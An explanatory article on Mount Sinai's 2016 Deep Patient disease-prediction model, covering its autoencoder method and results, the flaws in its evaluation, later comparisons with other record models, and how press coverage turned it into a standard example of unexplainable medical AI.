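# Deep Patient: Mount Sinai's 2016 disease-prediction model and the debate over medical AI that cannot explain itself

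## What was Deep Patient, and how did it work?

Deep Patient is a machine-learning method that predicts which diseases hospital patients will develop from their existing hospital records. Riccardo Miotto, Li Li, Brian Kidd and Joel Dudley built it at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, and the journal Scientific Reports published it on 17 May 2016. One program compressed each patient's record into a list of 500 numbers, without being told which diseases to look for. A second program used those numbers to estimate the patient's chance of receiving each of 78 diagnoses within a year. The predictions were better than those the team got from the uncompressed records. But nobody could readily say what any of the 500 numbers stood for, and the method became a standard example in the debate over medical AI whose predictions cannot be explained.

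Miotto, Li and Dudley presented a seven-page version, *Deep Learning to Predict Patient Future Diseases from the Electronic Health Records*, at an information-retrieval conference in Padua in March 2016. The later journal paper, *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016), describes the data, the network and the tests in full.

### The trouble with hospital records

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, medications, procedures, laboratory tests and doctors' notes. American hospitals adopted EHRs quickly after a 2009 law provided $30 billion in incentives. *Deep EHR* (Shickel, Tighe and colleagues, 2017) cites a count showing that nearly 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system, a ninefold increase since 2008. Hospitals use these systems mainly for archiving and administrative work such as billing, and research is a secondary use.

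Much of a medical record consists of codes. When a doctor diagnoses a disease, staff enter its code from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), such as 250.00 for type 2 diabetes. Drugs, procedures and laboratory tests have their own code systems, and usage varies between institutions. Even within one hospital, the same fact can be recorded in different ways. Miotto and colleagues give the example of a diabetic patient whose condition might appear as the code 250.00, as a high value on a blood test (haemoglobin A1C above 7.0), or only as a phrase in a doctor's note. Gaps in the record are also ambiguous, since a patient with no diabetes code may be healthy or may have seen a doctor elsewhere.

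Researchers usually dealt with this by asking an expert to choose the variables. To predict heart failure, a cardiologist would list the measurements and past conditions likely to matter, and a statistical model would weigh them. Shickel and colleagues call this work slow and dependent on trial and error, and repeat an old description of it as a "black art". Miotto and colleagues objected that the approach scales badly, since every new disease needs a new list, and that it misses any pattern the expert did not think to include.

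The Mount Sinai team used unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in data without being given the right answers. In supervised learning, a program receives examples together with the correct output, such as scans that doctors have already labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". An unsupervised program receives only the examples and finds patterns in them, such as which medical codes often appear together. Others had tried related methods on narrow medical problems. One group had used a network to distinguish gout from leukaemia by how a patient's uric acid measurements changed over time. The Mount Sinai team wanted a single description of each patient that could be used for any disease.

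### From 4.2 million files to one table

In March 2015 Mount Sinai's data warehouse held de-identified records for about 4.2 million patients. The team kept the roughly 1.2 million who had at least one ICD-9 diagnosis between 1980 and 2014. These patients had an average of 88.9 records each. The older records are sparser because the hospital completed its electronic system only in 2003, and some diagnoses and medications may have been lost when staff transferred earlier files.

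The team then split the data at 31 December 2013. The system could learn from records up to that date and had to predict the diagnoses made in 2014. The team also divided the patients into separate groups, so that no one whose record had helped build the system would appear in its test.

| Patients | How the team chose them | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 704,587 | At least five records by the end of 2013 | Learning the 500-number representation |
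| 200,000 | At least five records by the end of 2013 | Training the disease predictors |
| 5,000 | At least ten earlier records and a new diagnosis in 2014 | Tuning the settings |
| 76,214 | At least ten earlier records and a new diagnosis in 2014 | Final test |

(The paper gives the size of the largest group as 704,587 in one place and 704,857 in another, presumably because two digits were swapped.) Every test patient had a reasonably long history at the hospital and received at least one new diagnosis code in 2014. The test therefore measured how well the system could predict which disease was coming in patients who were all going to receive a new diagnosis that year.

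Next the team turned each patient's file into a row of numbers. They kept age, gender and race. They used software to map different names for the same drug, test or procedure onto a common vocabulary, and counted how often each diagnosis, medication, procedure and laboratory test appeared in the patient's record.

For laboratory tests, Deep Patient used only the number of times each test appeared in a patient's record. The researchers left out the results because some were text and others were values in different units with different normal ranges, which made them too varied to process at that scale. A patient with two normal blood-sugar readings therefore looked the same, on those tests, as a patient with two alarming ones. The data showed only that a doctor had thought the test worth ordering, which is informative for a rare test but much less so for a routine one.

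Counting also discarded the order of events. "We didn't handle time in this study," Miotto told an audience in California a year later, according to AuntMinnie's *'Deep patient' may point the way to better care* (2017). A drug taken before a heart attack counted the same as one prescribed after it. In *Deep representation learning of electronic health records to unlock patient stratification* (2020), Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues, including Miotto and Dudley, identified this as a gap in the earlier methods and built a successor that takes in medical events in sequence.

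Doctors' notes needed more work. Software tagged the medical terms, discarded those that the doctor had negated ("no sign of pneumonia"), and marked those that referred to the patient's family so that a mother's cancer would not count as the patient's own. This still left about 2 million distinct tags. The team reduced them with topic modelling, an unsupervised technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. They tried different numbers of topics on a million notes and settled on 300. Each note became a list of 300 proportions, and the team averaged these lists across all of a patient's notes.

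The result was a table with one row per patient and 60,238 columns, which the team calls descriptors. They removed any descriptor present in more than 80% of patients, because it would do little to tell patients apart, and any present in fewer than five patients. That left 41,072 descriptors. Even then, only about 200 million of the table's roughly 29 billion cells held anything other than zero. The team rounds this to 1%, but it is closer to 0.7%, or about 280 filled cells per patient.

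### Learning by filling in blanks

A neural network is a large formula made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Deep Patient used the sigmoid curve, s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

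An autoencoder is a neural network that has to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, turns the input into a code, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from that code. If the code is much shorter than the input, the network can succeed only by exploiting regularities in the data. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, added a complication: damage the input first, and require the network to restore the undamaged version. Deep Patient used this denoising autoencoder. For its first layer, training went like this:

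1. Take a patient's record x, a list of 41,072 numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Set a random 5% of them to zero, and call the damaged copy x̃.
2. Encode the damaged copy: y = s(Wx̃ + b). Here W is a grid of 500 × 41,072 weights, b is a list of 500 biases, and y is the code, 500 numbers long.
3. Decode it: z = s(W′y + b′). W′ is the transpose of W, meaning the same weights with rows and columns exchanged, so the decoder adds no new weights of its own.
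4. Compare z with the original, undamaged x by means of the cross-entropy, L = −Σ [xₖ ln zₖ + (1 − xₖ) ln(1 − zₖ)], where the sum runs over all 41,072 entries.
5. Change W, b and b′ slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a small batch of patients, then go on to the next batch.

The 5% is also the figure that Landi and colleagues used when they reran Deep Patient as a comparison for their own method.

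Suppose a record contains a diabetes code and a diabetes drug, each with the value 1, and the random blanking removes the drug before the record reaches the encoder. If the network restores the drug with a value of 0.8, that entry adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to the loss. If it restores the drug with a value of only 0.2, the entry adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The loss also penalizes filling in everything, because a value of 0.8 for a drug that the patient never took adds −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61.

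The same formula determines the size of the correction. With a sigmoid output and this loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the sum entering an output unit is z − x. That is −0.2 in the good case and −0.8 in the bad one, so the bad guess produces a correction four times as large. The correction strengthens the connections that run from the diabetes code, through the 500 units in the middle, to the drug. Over hundreds of thousands of records, the weights come to reflect which items occur together. No one has to label either item as related to diabetes, but the procedure also can't distinguish a link that comes from biology from one that comes from how a particular clinic fills in its forms.

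Miotto and colleagues had a medical reason for the blanking as well as a mathematical one. Real records have gaps, since staff forget to enter a diagnosis or a patient gets a prescription elsewhere, and the artificial blanks imitate them. Blanking five per cent of a patient's 41,072 entries affects about 2,050, but nearly all of those are already zero, so on average a patient loses only about 14 of roughly 280 filled entries.

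Deep Patient stacked three of these autoencoders, following the method in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010). After training the first, the team ran the complete records through its encoder, which produced 500 numbers for each patient. They then trained a second autoencoder, also with 500 units, to restore those numbers after some had been blanked in the same way. The third was trained on the output of the second. Blanking matters more in these upper layers because a layer with 500 inputs and 500 units could otherwise come close to copying its input. When some of the numbers are missing, the layer has to find dependencies among them.

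The 500 outputs of the third encoder are the patient representation, the "deep patient" of the title. The team expected each layer to combine the patterns of the layer below into more abstract ones, as image networks combine edges into contours and contours into faces. They chose the width of 500 and the amount of blanking by testing settings on the 5,000 patients reserved for tuning.

### From 500 numbers to 78 diseases

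The representation is a summary, which the team hoped hospitals would also use for other purposes, such as choosing treatments or finding patients for clinical trials. To predict disease, the team added a second stage that used patients' known diagnoses. They ran the records of 200,000 more patients through the finished network and, for each disease, trained a separate classifier to distinguish patients who had the disease from those who did not.

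The classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to reach a prediction. In Deep Patient, a tree might test whether the 212th of the 500 numbers exceeds 0.7 and, if it does, whether the 31st is below 0.4, continuing until it reaches a prediction about the disease. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A forest grows each tree from a different random sample of the patients, so averaging cancels out many of these patterns. The team chose random forests because they often do better than other standard classifiers and need little tuning, and used 100 trees per disease. For each test patient, the model produced 78 probabilities, one for each disease.

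The team selected the 78 diseases from a longer list. Thousands of ICD-9 codes overlap, so they used a Mount Sinai scheme that groups the codes into 231 general diseases, then dropped those with fewer than ten training patients. A practising physician reviewed the rest and removed conditions that could not be expected to be predictable from the records alone. These included HIV, which in the team's view depends on social behaviour that the data did not cover, and injuries and poisonings, which result from outside events. Labels such as "other form of cancers" were removed because they were too vague to be worth predicting. These choices are sensible, but they mean that any average over the 78 diseases includes only conditions that a doctor had already judged feasible to predict.

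The finished system was large by the standards of 2016 medicine. The first encoder had 41,072 × 500 connection weights, about 20.5 million, and the other two had 500 × 500 each, for a total of about 21 million. The forests contained 7,800 trees, 100 for each disease. To estimate a patient's risk of one disease, the system passed the patient's record through all 21 million weights and then through the 100 trees for that disease.

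## How well did it predict disease?

For each of the 76,214 test patients, the team compared the 78 probabilities with the diagnoses that doctors entered in 2014. Only diseases new to the patient's record counted, so predicting a repeat diabetes code did not improve the score. The team then repeated the test with other descriptions of the same patients in place of the 500 numbers, using random forests each time. The main baseline was the raw features, the 41,072 uncompressed record entries. The team also tried four older compression methods, of which principal component analysis (PCA) had the best AUC-ROC. PCA replaces many overlapping variables with a few weighted sums that keep as much as possible of the variation between patients.

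| Patient description | AUC-ROC | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features (41,072 entries) | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.084 |
| PCA (100 numbers) | 0.696 | 0.879 | 0.104 |
| Deep Patient (500 numbers) | 0.773 | 0.929 | 0.181 |

Deep Patient scored highest on all three measures, each averaged over the 78 diseases, and its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on all three.

### Reading the averages

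The AUC-ROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who went on to develop a disease than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Deep Patient scored about 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the raw features. The AUC-ROC measures only ranking and takes no account of how common the disease is. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2020) warn in *The application of unsupervised deep learning in predictive models* that it is a poor guide for rare events when the number of false alarms matters.

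Accuracy is the share of all yes-or-no answers that are correct. The team converted probabilities into answers by counting a score above 0.6 as a "yes", a cut-off they chose using the tuning patients. High accuracy means little when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients fall ill, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but identifies none of the patients who fall ill.

A program that always answered "no" would probably have beaten Deep Patient's 92.9% accuracy. The paper's other results imply that patients who received a new diagnosis within 180 days were diagnosed with about two of the 78 diseases each. Two out of 78 is 2.6%, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 97% of the time. The number of new diseases per patient must have been higher over the full year, but it would have had to exceed five to lower the program's accuracy to 92.9%.

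The F-score leaves out the easy cases, the patients correctly predicted not to get the disease. It combines precision P (the share of flagged patients who get the disease) with recall R (the share of those who get it whom the model flagged) in the formula 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either one is low. Miotto and colleagues report only the combined figure, and many pairs of precision and recall could produce 0.181. If the model caught half of the true cases, for example, an F-score of 0.181 would mean a precision of 0.11, or about one true case in every nine flagged patients. On the same assumption, the raw features would yield one in 22.

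A good ranking and a modest F-score often occur together. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) predicted discharge diagnoses at two American hospitals with an average AUC-ROC of 0.90 but an F-score of only about 0.40.

Some of the percentages in the 2016 paper are confusing. The team reports a 54% gain in F-score over raw features, but it calculated this by dividing the increase by the new score. The usual method is to divide by the old score, which gives a gain of 115%, so the F-score more than doubled. The team also reports AUC-ROC improvements of "more than 60%" for prostate cancer and attention-deficit disorders, without naming the comparison. The paper's table shows gains over raw features of 24% and 18%, respectively.

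### Results by disease

| Disease | Deep Patient | PCA | Raw features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes with complications | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.794 |
| Rectal and anal cancer | 0.887 | 0.821 | 0.863 |
| Liver and bile duct cancer | 0.886 | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| Congestive heart failure | 0.865 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.859 | 0.820 | 0.692 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.853 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Heart attack | 0.847 | 0.775 | 0.771 |

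These AUC-ROC scores cover ten diseases that the team chose to show in the paper. Across all 78 diseases, Deep Patient was outscored only on cancer of the brain and nervous system, where it scored 0.742 and PCA scored 0.757. Its gain over the raw features varied a lot by disease. It was small for rectal cancer and 0.167 for prostate cancer.

Every method scored below 0.600 on some very common conditions, including hypertension, diabetes without complications and disorders of lipid metabolism (such as high cholesterol). Miotto and colleagues attribute this to the data, which included counts of laboratory tests but not their results. Doctors test for these conditions at routine checkups, so healthy and ill patients have similar counts. The team expected that adding the results would improve the predictions.

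The contrast between the two kinds of diabetes probably has another cause. Patients about to receive a code for diabetes with complications often already have years of diabetes codes and drugs on file. To score well on that diagnosis, a model has to pick out which known diabetics are getting worse, or in many cases just which patients are diabetic. For uncomplicated diabetes, it has to find the disease before anyone has recorded it, which is much harder.

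### Ranking the diseases of a single patient

A doctor wants to know which disease a particular patient is likely to get, which AUC-ROC does not measure. The team therefore ranked each patient's predicted diseases, keeping only scores above 0.6, and checked the top of the list. Among the 16,374 patients who received a new diagnosis within 30 days, the top-ranked disease was correct 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the predictions used raw features. Among the 33,607 who received one within 180 days, it was correct 42% of the time, compared with 33% for raw features.

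When the model predicted three diseases for a patient, 28 to 29% of the predictions were right. Most patients did not receive three new diagnoses, so even a perfect model would have scored only 49 to 55%. The paper's figure of "about 55%" correct for three or more suggestions appears to be the model's score divided by that maximum.

These figures leave out everyone who received no new diagnosis in the period. Among all 76,214 test patients, the top-ranked disease was correct within 30 days for about 8% and within 180 days for about 18%. The figures would be lower still in an ordinary clinic, because every test patient received a new diagnosis code during the year.

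### The schizophrenia result

Schizophrenia later became the most quoted of the predictions. Deep Patient predicted it with an AUC-ROC of 0.853, which is a good score, but the raw features, a plain count of what was in the record, reached 0.791. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the raw features provided about four-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing, and the neural network added the remaining 0.062.

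The model had to predict a first schizophrenia code at Mount Sinai in 2014, but the illness itself may have begun much earlier. A patient could have spent years in treatment at another hospital, or had symptoms that doctors first recorded as depression. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) notes more generally that the documented onset of a disease is only a proxy for its true onset and may lag behind it.

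Patients' records may have contained signs of a disease before its diagnosis code was entered. Deep Patient used medications and doctors' notes, so its input could have included an antipsychotic prescription or a note that a doctor suspected schizophrenia. In that case, the model would partly have detected an illness that doctors had already noticed. Miotto and colleagues did not report testing this possibility, which they could have done by removing psychiatric drugs and notes from the input, or by leaving a year between the last input and the diagnosis.

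The paper also does not state explicitly whether the diagnoses of the 200,000 training patients came from a later period than the input data. If the periods overlapped, the random forests were trained to recognize the records of people already diagnosed with a disease such as schizophrenia. A high score in the test would then mean that a patient's record already resembled those records.

This is a general problem with hospital records. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, warns that a model can perform well by detecting the care around a suspected disease instead of its biological precursor. Some later researchers have taken precautions. *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a study of the risk of psychotic disorders, used notes from the two years before a reference event and excluded notes from the event itself,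 so that the input would not reveal the outcome.

### No doctors, no second hospital, no patients treated

The 2016 study did not compare Deep Patient's predictions with those of physicians reading the same files, so its results don't show whether the model found anything a doctor would have missed. The study also did not compare the model with the risk scores that hospitals already use. Rajkomar and colleagues did make that comparison for their own model. At one of their hospitals, its predictions of death made 24 hours after admission had an AUC-ROC of 0.95, against 0.85 for an early-warning score with 28 factors.

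All the patients came from Mount Sinai, and the team listed testing at other institutions as future work. A model trained on one hospital's records can perform poorly at another. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested a model pretrained on Stanford's records on patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. It did consistently worse than the same design trained on Columbia's own records, and worse than simpler models built for each task. Columbia's records are much denser than Stanford's, with an average of 118 distinct events per patient per year compared with 29.

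No one used Deep Patient's predictions to treat a patient. Even accurate predictions may not improve care if doctors ignore them or no treatment exists. Discussing their own retrospective results, Rajkomar and colleagues wrote that better care was "not a foregone conclusion" and that prospective trials were needed to show it.

There appears to be no record of the trained 2016 model being validated elsewhere or used in care. Four years later, Landi and colleagues were still planning to repeat their work on the successor model at other institutions. Outside checks were difficult across the field. *Deep Representation Learning of Patient Data from Electronic Health Records (EHR)* (Si, Du and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 studies that used deep learning to represent patients, and credits Miotto's team with introducing autoencoders for this purpose. The data were unavailable to others in 28 of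 the studies, and only 20 came with code.

### Did learned features keep winning?

Other groups could still test whether a compressed description of a patient predicts better than the original record, which was the idea behind Deep Patient. Early results were mixed.

*Representation Learning with Autoencoders for Electronic Health Records* (Sadati, Nezhad and colleagues, 2018) compared features from four kinds of network with the original variables. Its first dataset had 172 variables and only 91 patients, all African Americans with hypertension admitted by a Detroit emergency department. When random forests were used to predict a measure of heart damage, the best autoencoder features cut the typical error from 11.08 to 6.89.

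They then predicted how many days patients would stay in two kinds of intensive-care unit, using about 7,000 records from one and about 8,000 from the other. The stacked autoencoder, the model in the study most similar to Deep Patient, reduced the errors only slightly, from 1.65 to 1.59 days and from 1.38 to 1.31. A newer type, the variational autoencoder, reduced them to 0.20 and 0.14 days. An error of three to five hours is implausibly small for this task, and may mean that some of the inputs were recorded late in the stay.

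Wang and colleagues, who name Deep Patient as their inspiration, ran a much larger study. They took 104,398 hospital stays at eight hospitals around Chicago, described each with 469 variables, and used an autoencoder to compress these to 200. They compared a regression on the 200 learned features with a random forest and a LASSO model that both used the original variables. LASSO is a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. The table shows each model's precision when it catches 70% of true cases, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

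| Outcome | Learned features | Random forest, original variables | LASSO, original variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 19.0% | 18.5% | 19.7% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 55.9% | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Heart attack | 57.4% | 56.3% | 58.6% |
| Heart failure | 61.5% | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Pneumonia | 40.2% | 38.3% | 42.2% |

The learned features beat the random forest on four of the five outcomes, but LASSO beat the learned features on all five. In the 2016 study, Miotto's team tested the raw features only with random forests. At each split, a forest usually considers a small random selection of the variables, which can work poorly when there are 41,072 of them and nearly all are zero for any given patient. Part of Deep Patient's lead may therefore have come from a baseline poorly suited to the raw record. However, Wang's data were much tidier than Mount Sinai's,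 and an autoencoder helps less when experts have already reduced the record to 469 variables.

Mount Sinai's follow-up study found a clearer advantage for learned features, but on a different task. Landi and colleagues sorted patients with eight diseases into clusters and measured purity, the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common disease. Raw counts scored 0.18, a rerun of Deep Patient scored 0.24, and the new model, which processes events in sequence, scored 0.31. Each of the two rounds of testing included about 94,000 patients. Because these patients already had a diagnosis, the clustering task did not test whether the models could predict a new one. Even the best model's clusters were mostly mixed.

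### Large record models against simple counts

Researchers have since moved to far larger models, which they pretrain on millions of records and then adapt to particular predictions. The simple methods they compare these models with have improved too. The usual one is now a boosted-tree program such as XGBoost or LightGBM, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

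Models that count the codes in a patient's record have held up well at predicting new diagnoses. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared models on eight prediction tasks from EHRSHOT, a public set of hospital records. The count-based models grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted each one separately for the past year and for all earlier years. They had the best AUC-ROC on five tasks, and a pipeline of language models that summarised each patient in prose scored highest on the other three. CLMBR, a pretrained model that turns each record into a list of numbers much as Deep Patient did, did not score highest on any. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports results on the same benchmark, where CLMBR averaged 0.824 on hospital outcomes such as long stays, compared with 0.774 for boosted trees. On new diagnoses, CLMBR averaged 0.707, below the 0.749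 of ordinary logistic regression.

Jeanselme and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 tasks, using records from more than 6 million patients. Their main test had the same two stages as Deep Patient, a fixed representation followed by a simple classifier for each task. With up to 100,000 labelled patients at Columbia, two of the six models ranked above the best simple baseline on average, and the other four below it. Pretraining helped most when there were few labelled patients, except for rare conditions. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, found a similar advantage with records from 32 Japanese hospitals. Their best pretrained model beat LightGBM on all four tasks with at most 1,000 labelled patients for each, compared with 200,000 for Deep Patient's forests.

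Larger models also seem to predict disease better. The largest model in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) has 2.4 billion adjustable weights, more than a hundred times as many as Deep Patient's network. On American records, it reached an AUC-ROC of 0.933 for breast cancer and 0.931 for liver cancer, compared with 0.899 and 0.743 for LightGBM.

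Gupta, Delaney and Russo compared both approaches on intensive-care records in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (November 2026). They translated each record into plain English and trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to predict deaths and readmissions. It beat XGBoost trained on code counts in all four tasks, with an AUC-ROC of 0.887 against 0.817 for deaths in intensive care. Part of that advantage may come from laboratory values, which the counts left out. When they replaced the English descriptions with bare codes, the model's AUC-ROC fell to 0.772, below XGBoost's. They also tested a version of CLMBR as a fixed representation, without adapting it to each task. It beat the code counts on two of the four tasks and lost on the other two.

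## How did it become a standard example of unexplained medical AI?

The team that built Deep Patient was the first to point out that it was hard to interpret. Near the end of the 2016 paper, Miotto and colleagues wrote that the features a neural network learns are "not easily interpretable". They proposed adding a feature selection tool, a program that picks out the inputs that mattered most, so that doctors could see what had driven each prediction, but they did not report one in the study. They also left it to future work to identify the rules behind the better predictions, check whether any were new to medicine, and find a way to display them.

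These remarks take up a few lines in a paper mostly about performance. The team even saw it as an advantage that nobody could fully reconstruct a patient's file from the 500 numbers, since hospitals might then exchange the numbers more safely than the files themselves.

### Will Knight's essay

On 11 April 2017, MIT Technology Review published *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, an essay by the journalist Will Knight. It opens with an experimental self-driving car that the chip maker Nvidia had put on the roads of Monmouth County, New Jersey. A neural network controlled the car. It had learned from a human driver's example instead of following written driving rules, and it turned sensor readings directly into steering and braking commands. Knight wrote that if the car one day hit a tree or sat still at a green light, even its engineers might struggle to find out why.

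Knight argued that deep learning should not take over medical, financial and similar decisions until its makers understood it better and could answer for it to users. Otherwise, it would be hard to predict when the technology would fail. Mathematical models already helped determine who got parole or a loan, but someone with access to those models could work out how they produced their results. Tommi Jaakkola, an MIT machine-learning researcher, told Knight that nobody should "just rely on a 'black box' method" for an investment, a medical decision or a military one.

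In August 2016, Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* had already made this complaint about modern neural networks, warning that "Nobody knows quite how they work". Knight added two memorable examples. The first was the car, which might fail without anyone being able to explain why. The second was Deep Patient, which predicted disease well, though its own builders could not explain how. Joel Dudley, who led the Mount Sinai team, told Knight that many methods were "pretty good" at predicting disease from records, but "this was just way better".

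Doctors find schizophrenia notoriously hard to predict, yet the program seemed to predict it surprisingly well, and Dudley did not know how. Knight added that a tool of this kind should ideally give doctors the reasons for its predictions, both to reassure them and to justify a step such as changing a patient's drugs. He then quoted the remark by Dudley that made the case famous: "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

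Deep Patient's schizophrenia predictions would have seemed less puzzling alongside the paper's raw-feature score for the disorder, which was not much lower. Knight also wrote that the tool "offers no clue" to how it made the prediction, but the paper supports only the weaker claim that the team had not yet reported looking for one.

Mount Sinai publicised the essay on its website in a short notice headed *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*. The notice repeated "way better" but left out "we don't know how they work" and the puzzle. It also listed schizophrenia among the illnesses for which Deep Patient had found warning patterns, where Knight had named only liver cancer.

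Later in the essay, Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington described a method that highlights the words or parts of an image that counted most in a decision, but he thought truly interpretable AI was still a long way off. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who had been treated for breast cancer, wanted systems that could show doctors the evidence behind a pattern in medical text. Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, pointed out that people's explanations of their own behaviour are also incomplete, and suspected that some of what an intelligent machine does may never be possible to explain rationally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said people shouldn't trust a machine that can't explain itself better than they can.

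### The European right to an explanation

Knight reported that from the summer of 2018 the European Union "may require" companies to explain automated decisions to their users, and he doubted that this was possible for deep learning. Others were more definite. Ariel Bleicher's 2017 *Scientific American* article, *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, described the new rules as including a legal right to an explanation. Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* that anyone using a machine-learning algorithm "must be able to explain how a decision was reached". They gave the example of a doctor who may have to explain decisions made with such a program.

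The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made entirely by machine. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. The rule may not apply to a program that only advises a doctor.

Ching and colleagues also wanted explanations because models can be biased. Research patients are often unrepresentative of the population, and a network can pick up on irrelevant details of how someone collected the data. The more complex the network, the harder it is to tell when this has happened, so Ching's group thought researchers had to consider whether a model was interpretable enough for them to find its biases.

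### What else Dudley said

Dudley told Scientific American that the black box did not trouble him greatly as long as clinical trials showed that the models were safe, since "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes." This fuller account of his views was much more relaxed than his best-known sentence, which sounds like an objection to using such models.

He wanted to know the reasons mainly because they might help doctors understand and treat disease. He could not find out why Deep Patient had made a particular prediction, but he could gather patients with the same diagnosis and calculate how similar they were. According to Bleicher, this turned up connections between diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, including signs that the diabetes drug metformin protects some patients against Alzheimer's. She notes that the connections predate Deep Patient. Knowing which patients are similar also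 does not show which entries in their records led to a prediction.

Her other interviewees described more direct approaches. David Gunning managed a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He described one approach as experimenting on the network without looking inside it, for instance by showing it a picture of a cat one piece at a time to see which pieces produce the answer "cat". Alan Fern of Oregon State University wanted to look inside the network. A complete trace of every unit's activity would be "completely uninterpretable to a human", so his team proposed training a second network to identify the activity that mattered most in a given decision.

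Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, doubted that a single kind of explanation would suit everyone. A lawyer, a safety tester and an elderly person with a care robot all need to know different things. With a system like Deep Patient, a doctor might want the three record entries that raised a patient's predicted risk, and a regulator might want evidence that the model works equally well for different groups.

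### How the story changed in the retelling

Knight's essay spread quickly. The technology forum Slashdot posted it under the headline *A Big Problem With AI: Even Its Creators Can't Explain How It Works*, where it drew 389 comments. The website Big Medium quoted the schizophrenia passage at length as an example of "machines that we don't fully understand". Some of Knight's caution was lost in the retelling. He had written that Deep Patient "appears to anticipate" disorders like schizophrenia, but *The Black Box Has Dark Corners*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a system, evidently the same one, that "accurately predicted the onset" of such disorders.

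Other writers presented Deep Patient as good news. The Association of American Medical Colleges, in *Artificial intelligence transforms future medicine*, described it as "uncovering new insights and connections" in large amounts of health data. A brochure for the World Medical Innovation Forum (2018) praised its "quite remarkable" performance. The brochure gives figures close to the paper's, with "nearly 80" conditions and some 75,000 test patients, but it also calls schizophrenia "often vexing for clinicians to predict", a point that Knight made and the paper did not. By then, people who knew the paper's figures were apparently also repeating Knight's explanation of why they mattered.

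The writer David Weinberger opened his book *Everyday Chaos* (2019) with Deep Patient and drew a favourable lesson from its opacity. He writes that the program predicted disease from a mass of disconnected data, with no knowledge that a knock on the head can make people dizzy, or even that the arm bone is connected to the wrist bone. He argues more broadly that the world is more complicated than the simple rules people use to explain it. On this view, a machine that predicts well without such rules is a gain, because people can benefit from the complexity without first reducing it to something they understand.

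Scientists also kept citing the paper, which has 1,367 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. That count is a poor measure of the paper's fame as a cautionary tale, because researchers also cite it simply as an early method for turning hospital records into numbers. Ching and colleagues cited it this way in a survey of neural networks for health records.

Several of these accounts differ from the paper on points of fact.

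| Account | Claim | What the 2016 paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | The data had "hundreds of variables" | 41,072 variables |
| Knight and Scientific American | The data included test results | Only counts of how often each test appeared |
| Scientific American | 12 years of records | Records from 1980 to 2013, with up to 12 years of follow-up per patient |
| Dudley, in Scientific American | 90 diseases | 78 diseases |
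| Dudley, in Scientific American | The team never talked to an expert | A physician helped to select the diseases |
| Ching and colleagues | "Over 90% accuracy" | 92.9%, probably less than a program that always answered "no" would score |
| Weinberger | Sometimes more accurate than physicians | No comparison with physicians |

Knight's reference to hundreds of variables is a harmless slip, because his argument doesn't depend on the figure. He may have been thinking of the 500 numbers that the network produced. Dudley's remark about experts is fair if he meant only the network, because nobody told it what to look for. But the remark is misleading about the whole system, because the second stage learned from diagnoses that doctors had made.

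The mistake about test results matters more, because a reader who thinks the program had patients' blood-sugar levels will assume it detected early biological signs of disease, when it may have been picking up doctors' suspicions instead.

Weinberger's claim about physicians is the most serious error. His first endnote cites the 2016 paper, but the paper could not have shown this, because the study counted a prediction as correct only if a doctor later entered the same diagnosis. The idea may have come from the press coverage. Bleicher introduced Deep Patient immediately after writing that neural networks sometimes outperform humans, and said it could forecast a diagnosis "months before a doctor would make the call". Knight described the program's success at predicting schizophrenia alongside doctors' difficulty in doing so. Neither reported a direct comparison, but readers could easily assume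 there had been one.

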